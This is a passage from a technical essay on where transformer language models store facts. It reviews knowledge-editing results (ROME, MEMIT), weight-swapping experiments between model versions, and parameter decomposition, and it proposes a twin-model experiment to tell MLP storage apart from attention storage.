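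The choice of u determines the side effects. If u pointed in the same direction as k*, the edit would work equally well for France, but the output for Spain would fall to about −1.8, and the model would answer "London" for Spain too. ROME uses statistics about activations on a large body of text to find a u that changes the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several MLP layers. It computes the change that best fits the new facts while preserving the outputs for a large sample of existing ones.

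The equation has a solution for any matrix W, as long as k* isn't zero. We could apply it to an attention layer's output weights, or to a matrix of random numbers. We could also use it to make the toy model answer "London" for Spain, even though the model stored nothing about Spain. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer's output can determine the answer, but not that the layer stored the original answer.

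### Tracing does not predict where edits work

If tracing and editing both reveal where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, then used ROME to edit it at nine layers, one at a time. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

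At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found a larger effect. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, yet tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

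The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Other experiments by Hase and colleagues largely answer the objection that nearly all the edits succeeded, leaving little for tracing to explain. These experiments used four editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so much was left to explain, but the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2%. Its contribution was largest in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Experiments on GPT-2 XL and on a second set of facts supported the main result.

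Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what many other layers contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They traced and edited only MLP layers, so their results don't show whether attention stores facts. The results also don't show that tracing is wrong. Tracing might correctly find the activations that carry a fact, while editing works wherever a change has enough influence on later layers. But Meng and colleagues had used successful edits to support their conclusions from tracing. If the two methods test different things, as Hase and colleagues argue, the edits add no support to those conclusions.

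### Edits that leave the old fact in place

If an edit overrides a fact without replacing it, the old answer should still be in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a way to bring it back. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each to a different fact, and trained one mask for all of them. The mask is a list of positions in the edited matrix where the weights become zero. They then tried it on edits it had not been trained on, and did the same for MEMIT, where they masked one of the edited layers:

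| Method | Model | Weights set to zero | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model again assigns the old answer a higher probability than the new one. In GPT-2 XL, the model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's for 77% of the new ROME edits. The mask can't have memorised the old answers one by one, because it worked on facts that were not in its training data. It even reversed 77% of ROME edits for ten relations it was not trained on.

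Holmov and colleagues then kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, although more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. They don't report the effect of a random mask of the same size, so some of the fall might come from general damage to the layer.

To see how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer raised the score of the answer in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer contributed about 35 times as much as normal, and later attention layers then contributed far more than usual. The edited model gave the new answers an average probability of 87%, whereas the unedited model had given the old answers less than 5%. The mask removed most of the extra attention contribution and left the later MLPs largely unchanged. Holmov and colleagues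 conclude that ROME and MEMIT write such a strong signal that the later attention layers pick it up instead of retrieving the old fact.

The evidence that the old fact survives is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. Holmov and colleagues measured how much attention layers add to the answer, not how strongly their heads attend to the subject. If an MLP writes a much larger vector at the subject, a head that attends as before will carry a much larger vector to the end of the prompt. The separate-roles account, in which MLPs supply the fact and attention moves it, also predicts this larger contribution.

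Either way, the result weakens the argument from editing, which assumes that the new answer replaced the old one in the MLP. If the old answer is still in the model and a strong enough signal can override it, the edit could succeed wherever the old answer was stored.

The result doesn't weaken the claim that MLPs store facts. The surviving answer could be in other MLP layers or in the 90% of the edited matrix that the mask leaves unchanged. In the decomposition by Holmov and colleagues, later MLPs processed the old fact much as they had before the edit, and the paper leaves open the possibility that MLPs store the facts. The best evidence for MLP storage, from Geva and colleagues, also doesn't depend on editing.

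*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that old answers survive editing. In one example, an edited Llama 3 model names the new president of the United States when asked directly, but goes back to Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Xie and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to certain heads in later layers, whose output matrices they say encode the old answer. However, the prompts that trigger the reversals all contain the old answer or a description of it, so the heads could be copying it from the text. A head that copies "Biden" also needs an output matrix that can write "Biden", so finding the old answer in that matrix doesn't show that the head stores the fact.

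### Editing attention as well

If attention stores some of the facts, an edit that changes only MLPs would leave part of the old fact behind, and changing attention too should help. Liu and colleagues built on this idea with a method that applies MEMIT-style updates to the output weights of attention layers as well as to MLPs. Attention's share of the update depends on the size of its tracing effects, and was 30% in Qwen2.5-7B and 10% in Mistral-7B.

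These are the success rates after 500 simultaneous edits to a set of question-answering facts:

| Model | MEMIT | Editing attention and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 92.1% |

The gains were small here and somewhat larger on a second set of facts, where success in Mistral-7B rose from 72.2% to 77.8%. But with 300 edits to the question-answering facts in Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit, which edits only MLPs, reached 95.0%, while this method reached 94.0%. Liu and colleagues also found that success declined when they gave attention too large a share.

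These gains could arise because attention holds a minority of each fact. They could also arise if attention holds none of it, because the method has more matrices to change. In Qwen2.5-7B, it edits three attention layers in addition to five MLP layers, so a fairer comparison would let an MLP-only method edit three more MLP layers. The editing equation works for attention weights whatever they contain, so a successful edit to attention proves no more about storage than a successful edit to an MLP. In both cases, the researchers choose which matrix to change, so the experiment can't show which weights would have changed if the model had learned the new fact through ordinary training.

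### Finding a fact whose place we know

An edited model is still useful for testing methods meant to find facts, because we know which weights changed. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) examined GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after edits made with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. They measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the last token raised the probability of the old and the new answer. They analysed about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

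The pattern was similar for all four methods. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. MLPs did little to promote the new answer in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in Llama 2.

In addition to taking these measurements, Cao and colleagues changed activations directly. They fitted a map from activations that go with the old answer to activations that go with the new one, and applied it while the model was running. In GPT-2 XL, applying the map to attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer for 98% of 120 facts. Applying it to MLP outputs in the same layers did so for 3%. In Llama 2, the figures for layers 13 to 31 were 94% for attention outputs and 0% for MLP outputs.

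This is weaker evidence for attention than it first appears. In the ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new fact came from a change to one MLP matrix in layer 17, yet measuring contributions at the last token still pointed mainly to attention. In the experiments with changed activations, the new fact was in the map that the researchers had fitted, not in the model's weights, and the method again pointed to attention. The method finds the components that deliver an answer, so it can't be used to determine where an unedited model stores its facts.

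## What swapping weights between models shows

In an editing experiment, researchers choose which matrix will hold the new fact, but in a weight swap, the fact's location depends on training. Researchers take two versions of a model, only one of which has learned certain facts, and copy some of that version's weights into the other. If the other version can then recall the facts, the copied weights contain what it was missing. This resembles the test that could show whether a head stores facts or decodes them, in which we suppose that France moves its capital to Lyon and see which weights have to change.

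### Changing the weights but not the stream

A weight swap distinguishes the head from the MLP in the toy model, which activation patching could not do because patching either one produced the right answer. Suppose an earlier version of the model had not yet learned France's capital. Its head was the same, but the key of neuron 1 was (0, 0, 1, 0), so the neuron responded to "capital" and ignored "France". Given "France capital", both neurons in this version have an activation of 1, their contributions cancel, and "Paris" gets 50%. Copying in the later version's head changes nothing, because the two heads are identical, but copying in its MLP raises the probability of "Paris" above 99%.

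Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, point out another advantage of swapping weights. Patching the residual stream at layer 20 replaces everything the earlier layers have written with the results of another run, so it is hard to tell whether a component adds new information or passes on what earlier layers computed. After a weight swap, each layer still reads the stream that the model itself has produced. The swapped layer applies different weights to that stream and adds the result without deleting anything computed earlier.

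However, a swap can only reveal differences between two models. If both models store part of a fact in identical weights, copying those weights has no effect. Most swaps also compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts), and fine-tuning might not store facts in the same places as the original training.

### Invented films

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B. The training data was almost 10,000 texts about 1,000 invented films, each starring two real actors paired at random. The texts were generated from ten templates, some written like short articles and others like questions and answers. The models were then tested on prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", which they should complete with the co-star's name.

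An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's top five predictions. Nief and colleagues chose this loose measure because a model may also give a high probability to continuing with the film's title or a word such as "the".

They call their method dynamic weight grafting, which is also the title of a revised version of the paper. "Dynamic" means that the weights can change from one token to the next. For example, the model might process "Brad Pitt" with the fine-tuned weights and the rest of the prompt with the original ones. When a later position attends to "Brad Pitt", it uses what the fine-tuned weights produced there.

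| Positions that use the fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | close to that of the fully fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| Every position except those | near zero, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |

The last two rows show two pathways, each sometimes enough without the other. In the enrichment pathway, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star to the stream at the actor's name, and the original weights retrieve it at the end of the prompt. In the recall pathway, the original weights process the name and add nothing about the new film, so the fine-tuned weights at the last token have to supply the co-star.

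Enrichment matches the first step of recall that Geva and colleagues described, in which early MLPs add properties of the subject to the residual stream. It also supports part of the separate-roles account, because the original weights at the last token could sometimes retrieve the right co-star even though they had never been trained on the invented films. They must use some general procedure, which fits the account's claim about attention near the end of a prompt. But these swaps changed all the weights used at the actor's name, including the embeddings, so they don't show which weights did the enriching.

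The recall pathway is harder to fit into the three steps, in which the last token selects a property that the subject's stream already contains. In these experiments, models could also look up the co-star at the last token. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Nief and colleagues suggest that the newer models have more expressive attention, but the models also differ in training data, activation functions and normalisation.

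GPT-2 XL seems to have another way to retrieve facts. It still performed fairly well when every position except the last used the fine-tuned weights, whereas the other models scored near zero. Nief and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL can extract the fact at positions between the name and the last token, then pass it to the last token.

The pattern was similar for invented actors and for real films with the wrong casts. It also appeared in Gemma after fine-tuning on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films and five rewordings of each, although each pathway was weaker on its own. Each was also weaker alone when Nief and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed ordinary text into the training data, so part of the redundancy may come from training heavily on a narrow set of texts.

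### Which weights recall the co-star

Fine-tuning teaches a model the form of the texts as well as the facts in them. If copying some fine-tuned weights into the original model helps it answer, those weights might contain a co-star's name, or they might only make the model more likely to predict an actor's name after "starred in a movie with". To separate these explanations, Nief and colleagues trained a task model, which had learned the form of the texts but could not answer the test prompts, and a relation model, which could answer them.

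The experiment used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on a fact in one order usually can't recall it in the other. The task model was trained on each pair of actors in one order only, such as "Tom Cruise" followed by "Josh Hartnett", while the relation model was trained on both orders. A prompt that names Hartnett and asks for his co-star is therefore easy for the relation model and very hard for the task model, although both were trained on many sentences of this kind.

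Nief and colleagues next copied parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. They copied the value weights and the output weights, which together form each OV matrix, separately. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output weights and the MLPs restored nearly as much accuracy as copying all the attention weights and the MLPs. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers, about four in each model. When they left out the output weights and copied only the MLPs, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

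The query, key and value weights therefore contained little that was specific to the tested facts. One would expect this if attention finds and reads the actor's name the same way for every film. But if MLPs stored everything and attention only moved information, one might also expect the MLPs alone to be enough, and they were not.

The output weights could matter for two reasons. They might hold part of the link between the actors, so that a head reads "Josh Hartnett" and writes something that points towards "Tom Cruise". Or they might turn the name into a signal that the new MLPs respond to, in which case the MLPs would still hold the link. Nief and colleagues favour the second explanation and write that the output weights "trigger" recall in the MLPs, but their swaps are compatible with both explanations.

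The control may also hide any weights that help with both orders, because the task model had already learned every pair in one order. If both models contain such weights, a swap would not reveal them. The small effect of the query, key and value weights shows only that they hold little of what the second order requires in addition to the first.

In a further experiment, Nief and colleagues copied weights from both trained models into the original one. At the last token, the query, key and value weights came from the task model, and the output weights and MLPs came from the relation model. Recall was good only when the task model's attention weights were also used at the first actor's name. These weights probably prepare the name in a form that the last token can use. They probably don't supply the co-star, since the task model couldn't answer the prompt.

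These results give MLPs at the last token a larger role than ablation did. According to Nief and colleagues, Geva and colleagues found that knocking out attention harmed recall more than knocking out MLPs. The two findings are compatible, because removing attention also stops the subject's name from reaching the last token, where the MLPs need it to recall a co-star, while in a swap the heads still move the name there.

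The component swaps covered only the recall pathway, so they don't show whether MLPs or attention heads enrich the stream at the actor's name.

### Old MLPs with new attention

A simpler task makes it possible to swap all the attention or MLP weights at once. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits to predict each bit from the ones before it. Since the bits are random, a model can't exceed 50% accuracy on a new sequence except by luck, and any higher accuracy on the training set must come from memorisation.

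For the swap, they used models with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP:

1. They trained a model on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and saved its weights.
2. They replaced the whole set with new random sequences and trained the model for another 40,000 steps. It learned the new set and forgot the old one.
3. They combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved before the change, and tested this hybrid on the old sequences without further training.

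The hybrid recalled the old sequences at above-chance accuracy. The final model had forgotten them, so putting back the old MLP must have restored something specific to those sequences. This is direct evidence that the MLP stored at least part of what the model had memorised.

How much the old MLP stored is less clear. The paper plots the hybrid's accuracy but describes it in the text only as above chance, which could be anything over 50%. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the reverse swap, which would combine the old attention weights with the new MLP. If that hybrid stayed at 50%, there would be good reason to think that attention held none of the old sequences in a form the new MLP could use. If it beat chance, attention would have stored some of them too. Without the reverse swap, the experiment supports the claim that MLPs store memories but can't test whether attention does too.

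Nguyen and colleagues showed one of these models 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained simple classifiers to identify each sequence from the activations. Classifiers that used the attention output were over 80% accurate from early in training. Those that used the MLP output stayed well below 50% and later got worse. Attention seems to give the MLP a summary that distinguishes the sequences, and the MLP turns it into a prediction of the next bit. That prediction requires much less information about the sequence.

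This summary also works for new sequences. At regular intervals during training, the researchers copied the model, froze its attention weights and trained only the MLP on sequences outside the training set. Copies made later in training memorised these sequences better, especially in larger models. An MLP can therefore store new sequences while attention stays the same. Many heads also read from fixed positions, such as the same few early bits, however much of the sequence the model had seen. Such a head can work for any set of sequences, which helps explain why the models learned the second set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

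If the MLP stores the sequences, a wider MLP should hold more of them, but a separate test only partly supported this. With training time fixed, widening the MLP reduced the loss considerably until the MLP was about as wide as the residual stream, and very little after that. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the MLP was no longer the limiting factor. In their theory, the attention heads can pass on only a limited amount of information about each sequence, so an MLP may have room for more sequences than it can learn to tell apart.

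### MLPs built to hold facts

If researchers put the facts into an MLP themselves, they don't have to find out where training stored them. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights of such an MLP from a list of facts. Each fact links an input vector, called the key, to one of many possible answers. The MLP stores the fact if its output for that key gives the right answer a higher score than any other answer.

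A small example shows how one gated neuron can store two numbers. Suppose the key for France's capital is (1, −1, 0) and the key for its language is (1, 0, −1). The neuron's gate vector is (1, 0, 0) and its other input vector is (0, −5, −7). Its activation is the product of two factors:

- The gate gives ReLU(1) = 1 for both keys, so the neuron is on.
- The other vector gives 5 for the capital and 7 for the language.

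The neuron therefore outputs 5 or 7, depending on the question. Two more neurons, with gates (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), stay off for these keys because their gates receive 0 or −1. They can store numbers for other keys, such as (−1, 1, 0).

One number is rarely enough to identify an answer, so the full construction repeats this to produce a short code for each fact. A final matrix expands the code into a vector that gives the right answer the highest score. If the answers' vectors are well spread out, the code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For keys without such a convenient form, Dugan and colleagues choose the gates at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other weights.

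Their constructed MLPs needed about 20 times as many parameters as MLPs trained on the same facts. *MLPs are Hebbians*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reduced this to 6 to 10 times with a different construction. Trained MLPs therefore store facts more efficiently than any of these designs and may work differently.

Dugan and colleagues tested whether a transformer can use such a memory by hiding one key among meaningless tokens and asking a one-layer transformer for the matching answer. Attention had to find the key and pass it to the MLP. In a separate language task, they replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts. The transformer gave the new answers accurately without further training, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%.

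*MLPs are Hebbians* repeated the swap with invented facts about books and their authors. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that already contained the facts, then replaced that MLP with one in which up to 10% of the facts were different. They scored the result from 0 to 1 on whether the changed facts were right, whether the others stayed intact and whether the changes also worked in reworded prompts. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999, while AlphaEdit, the best of the editing methods they compared it with, scored 0.550. Perplexity on other tokens rose by 2%.

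The separate-roles account is true of this model. Swapping the MLP brings in the new facts, and the rest of the model works almost as before. But the researchers made the account true by putting the facts into the MLP and freezing it while the other weights learned to use it. Like Ravfogel and colleagues' embedding swap, the experiment shows where a transformer can keep its facts but doesn't establish where an ordinary language model keeps them.

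### When the parts don't fit together

No swap between models that had learned their facts through ordinary training worked as cleanly. Attention might have held some of the facts in those models. Another possible reason is that layers adapt to one another when they train together (co-adaptation), so a layer from one model may not correctly process the signals it receives in another.

In the toy model, the head writes "France came earlier" into the second coordinate, where neuron 1 reads it. Suppose another model's head writes the same message into the first coordinate, so that the stream at "capital" is (1.5, 0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 1.5, 1, 0). If we copy the toy model's MLP into this model, neuron 1 reads a 0 in the second coordinate, both neurons have an activation of 1, and "Paris" gets 50%. The swap fails even though the MLP contains the fact and the head writes the right message.

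An MLP that stores every fact can still fail inside a transformer if attention slightly changes its input. In one experiment from *MLPs are Hebbians*, the researchers trained the attention weights, froze them, and then inserted MLPs of different sizes that had learned the facts separately. Some of these MLPs stored every fact when they received the exact keys, but the transformer still gave many wrong answers because their margins were too small. The margin is the difference between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If "Paris" scores 1.00 and "Rome" scores 0.98, the MLP stores the fact, but a small change in its input could put "Rome" first. Attention causes such changes because it mixes a little of the surrounding tokens into the key. The transformer became accurate only once the smallest margin was well above zero.

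Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off between how many facts an MLP could store for its size and how easily a transformer could use it. The least usable MLPs were those whose output changed a lot when their input changed slightly.

A swap that fails, even partly, is therefore weak evidence that the copied weights lack the facts. When Nief and colleagues copied MLPs without the attention output weights, accuracy dropped. The output weights may have stored some of the information, or the MLPs may have worked less well without the output weights they had trained with. The swapped models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words or punctuation, and Nief and colleagues suggest that mixing features from two models may be responsible.

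Large mismatches are unlikely in these experiments because all the versions of a model started from the same weights. Using every fine-tuned weight at the actor's name and the last token nearly restored accuracy, even though the other positions still used the original weights. Two models trained from different random starting weights might use unrelated directions for the same feature, so a failed swap between them would be very weak evidence about storage.

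Co-adaptation also complicates the swap with bit sequences. The new attention weights may represent the old sequences slightly differently from the ones the old MLP trained with, so the hybrid may recall less than the old MLP contains. The new attention weights might also have kept some information about the old sequences that the old MLP could use but the new MLP no longer could. The final model's failure on those sequences doesn't rule this out. In that case, the hybrid's accuracy would come partly from attention, and it is hard to say how much without the reverse swap.

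## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

Each existing weight-swap experiment left out important combinations, such as old attention weights with a new MLP. A better experiment would swap every kind of weight, alone and in combination. Before running it, researchers should write down what each account predicts, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

### Twins that learn different facts

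The experiment could work like this:

1. Take a partly trained language model and make two copies, twin A and twin B.
2. Invent three sets of people (A, B and C). Give each person a random employer, birth city and field of study, each from a list of 20.
3. Train twin A on sets A and C, and twin B on sets B and C. Use the same sentence templates, the same number of repetitions and the same ordinary text for both.
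4. Sort the trained weights into five groups: embeddings, QK parts, value weights, output weights and MLPs. Build a hybrid for every way of taking each group from one twin or the other. This gives 2⁵ = 32 models, including the twins themselves.
5. Test all 32 models on all three sets.

Both twins learn the same kinds of sentences, so any difference in recall between them should come from the facts. If we copy weights from twin A into twin B, recall of set A measures what the copied weights add, and recall of set B measures what the model loses with the weights they replace. The 32 models include every swap in both directions.

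Set C tests whether the parts of a hybrid work together. Both twins can recall these facts, so if a hybrid can't, its weights probably don't work together, and its failure on set A would be weak evidence about storage. If it recalls set C but not set A, the copied weights probably lack something needed to recall set A.

A separate unembedding matrix would be a sixth group, which doubles the number of models to 64. Choosing separately for every layer is impossible because 24 layers would give more than 10²⁹ combinations, a problem that Nief and colleagues also mention in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. It makes more sense to swap whole groups first, then split the groups that matter by layer and token position.

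### A main effect and an interaction

Suppose only the MLPs and the output weights affect recall, so the other groups can come from either twin. The table shows two invented outcomes, listing recall of set A first, then set B. Guessing among 20 options gives 5% recall.

| MLPs from | Output weights from | Pure main effect (A / B) | Pure interaction (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin A | Twin A | 85% / 5% | 85% / 5% |
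| Twin A | Twin B | 85% / 5% | 5% / 5% |
| Twin B | Twin A | 5% / 85% | 5% / 5% |
| Twin B | Twin B | 5% / 85% | 5% / 85% |

In the main-effect column, copying twin A's MLPs into twin B raises recall of set A by 80 percentage points. Copying the output weights adds nothing, whether or not the MLPs are copied too. We would expect this if the MLPs held all the facts.

The interaction is the gain from copying both groups minus the sum of the gains from copying each alone. In the interaction column, copying either group alone doesn't raise recall, but copying both raises it by 80 points, so the interaction is 80 − (0 + 0) = 80 points. In the main-effect column, it is 80 − (80 + 0) = 0.

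An interaction could mean that each fact is split between the two groups, or that the twins use different internal codes, which set C should reveal. It could also arise only because accuracy is all or nothing. Suppose the right employer starts 3 points behind the leading wrong one, and the MLPs and the output weights add 2 points each. Neither is enough alone, but together they put the right answer 1 point ahead. Accuracy then shows a pure interaction, although the two contributions add up. Researchers should therefore also record how far the right answer is ahead of or behind its closest rival.

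Value and output weights will interact in any case, because a head multiplies them. If training raises one value weight and the matching output weight from 1 to 3, their product rises from 1 to 9, a gain of 8. Copying only one of the trained weights raises the product to 3, a gain of 2, so the two separate gains add up to only 4.

### Relearning, editing and damage

Another test is to erase a suspected store and measure how quickly the model relearns the facts. We could reset twin A's MLPs to their values in the original checkpoint, which was not trained on set A, and then train the model on set A again. If attention or the embeddings still hold part of the facts, the model should relearn them faster than it learns new ones.

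The comparison needs care, because models get faster at memorising with practice. In the 12-layer models from *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, the number of exposures needed to memorise a sequence fell with its frequency rank k roughly as k^−0.7. Over the range where this held, a sequence 100 times rarer needed about 1/25 as many exposures, probably because the model memorised it later in training, when it had become better at memorising.

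The remaining weights might also recognise the people in set A without holding any facts about them. To control for both problems, we could shuffle the answers for half of these people before retraining. If the model learns the original answers faster than the shuffled ones, the remaining weights must still contain information about the answers.

A third test checks whether an edit carries over to implied facts. We could give an invented person a new employer by training a single group of weights, then ask who employs her and in which city she works. If the model uses the same stored fact for both questions, changing it should change both answers. An edit elsewhere may only override the answer about her employer. Cohen et al. and Zhong et al. have built benchmarks for such chains of facts.

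This is the weakest test, because models often fail at chains for other reasons. It should include only chains the model got right before the edit. It should also use invented employers, so that the model can't have learned the person's city separately.

The fourth test measures which other facts a model loses when we remove one. For each of several hundred facts, we would look for the smallest set of MLP weights whose removal makes the model lose that fact, and record which others disappear too. We would then do the same with attention weights and with random weights. If single neurons act as memory cells, few other facts should disappear. If the facts are in superposition, the model should also lose some unrelated ones. If the MLP is only a selector, the model should lose the same relation for many subjects at once, such as everyone's employer. Each fact needs several searches, because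 Bayazit and colleagues found very different sets of weights for the same facts.

One informative test is to classify a model's mistakes, which requires no intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with one-layer models that were too small to store all their facts. With trainable embeddings, 84% of the errors were the right subject's answer to a different question, such as someone's birth city instead of their employer. With frozen embeddings and about the same accuracy (57%), 39% were. Chance would give 0.37%, because only 15 of the 4,096 possible answers belong to the same subject's other relations. In a deep model, however, the same kind of error could also occur if early MLPs retrieved many facts about a subject and a later layer selected the wrong one.

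### The predictions

These are the predictions for twin B after it receives weights from twin A, and for the other tests. "Widely spread" means that no single component stores a fact, so it matters how many weights are copied but not which ones.

| Test | MLP storage | Shared with attention | Storage in embeddings | Widely spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of set A after copying only MLPs | High | Partial | Near guessing | Same as for equally many random weights |
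| After copying only value and output weights | Near guessing | Partial | Near guessing | Same as for equally many random weights |
| After copying only embeddings | Near guessing | Near guessing | High | Same as for equally many random weights |
| Relearning set A after resetting the MLPs | Original answers no faster than shuffled ones | Original answers faster | Little or nothing to relearn | Original answers faster |
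| Edit to MLPs carries over to implied facts | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Other facts lost when removing MLP weights for one fact | Few with memory cells, more with superposition | Same as for MLP storage | Same relation for many subjects | Same as for equally many random weights |
| Errors that answer a different question about the right subject | Less common | Less common | Most errors | No clear prediction |

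No account predicts that copying the QK parts alone will transfer many facts. If it did, all four would need revising.

The embedding predictions depend on both twins selecting facts in the same way. If the twins learned different ways, copying the embeddings alone would fail, and set C should again show the mismatch.

Real models will probably not match any column exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied where Pythia models learn to repeat training texts word for word. This learning involved weights throughout the model but was concentrated in the lower layers and the MLPs. A similar result for facts would fall between the first, second and fourth columns, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it is present.

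### Controls

Several other explanations could produce the same results:

- **Number of weights.** A standard MLP has four times as many weights as the value and output weights together, so it could transfer more facts just because it is larger. Halving its width would make it the same size as the whole attention layer.
- **General damage.** A hybrid may forget set B because the swap disrupts the whole model. To check, we can add random changes to twin B's MLPs that are as large as the difference between the twins' MLPs. If recall of set B falls just as far, the loss after the real swap is weak evidence that the MLPs held those facts.
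- **Guessing.** A model can learn which answers are possible without learning who they belong to. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calculates that random guessing from its lists of 20, 16 and 12 answers would be right 6.5% of the time. Models whose learned changes were confined to the early or the middle MLPs scored 5.8% and 6.0%, which is no evidence that they had learned any facts. The untrained model scored below 0.1%, so it would have been a misleading baseline.
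- **Length of names.** The experiment needs names of one token and of several, since the embeddings might hold facts only for single-token names.
- **Architecture.** Tracing gave different results for GPT and Qwen models, so one model family isn't enough. Mixture-of-experts models also need a separate group for the router, which chooses the experts for each token. If twin A's router sends a name to expert 5 and twin B's router sends it to expert 12, copying the experts without the router could fail even though expert 5 contains the fact.

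The twins should also learn the facts alongside plenty of ordinary text, because heavy training on a narrow set of texts may have caused some of the redundancy that Nief and colleagues found.

### Finding parts without assuming heads or layers

All these tests group weights by their place in the architecture, but the mechanism behind a fact might use parts of several heads and a direction shared by many neurons. Parameter decomposition tries to find such mechanisms without assuming their boundaries. It writes the model's weights as a sum of components that are as simple as possible, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text.

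Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method let a component extend across the whole model but penalized it for using more layers or higher-rank matrices than necessary. A single component could therefore contain both the head and neuron 1 of the toy model. However, each component took up as much memory as the whole model. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq and colleagues used smaller pieces, each an outer product within one matrix. Researchers can later group the pieces that tend to be active together.

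A matrix can be split into pieces in many ways. The method favors splits where the pieces not needed for a given input can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output. Testing only their joint removal could miss pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score.

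Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this requirement stricter by searching for the removals that do the most damage. They point out that without such a requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every training text and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly. Any model would then look like a lookup table, regardless of how it worked.

The method decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position. Most of the attention pieces examined extended across several heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece together made several heads attend to recent tokens. A swap that copies one head at a time would split this mechanism.

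The model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that seemed to explain this:

- Two pieces in the first MLP respond to "princess" and write information associated with women.
- Two pieces in the last attention layer carry this information to "lost".
- Two pieces in the third MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 90%. This looks like the separate-roles account, with an MLP supplying a property of the subject and attention moving it. But when the researchers kept the six pieces and searched for the most damaging way to remove the others, the probability fell below 0.05%. In the same test, a larger set of 150 pieces gave a probability of 44%. The six-piece explanation therefore describes one route to the answer but leaves out most of what the model uses.

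The word "her" is also not a fact triple. The decomposition left out the embeddings, so the results can't test whether facts are stored there. The decomposition is imperfect. When the model used only the pieces the method marked as necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging removals broke the decomposition completely.

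Larger models require a different approach. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, train the pieces to reproduce the output of a single matrix and link each piece to a feature in the model's activations. To test the pieces, they gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick out the odd one. For an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces. With pieces from the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

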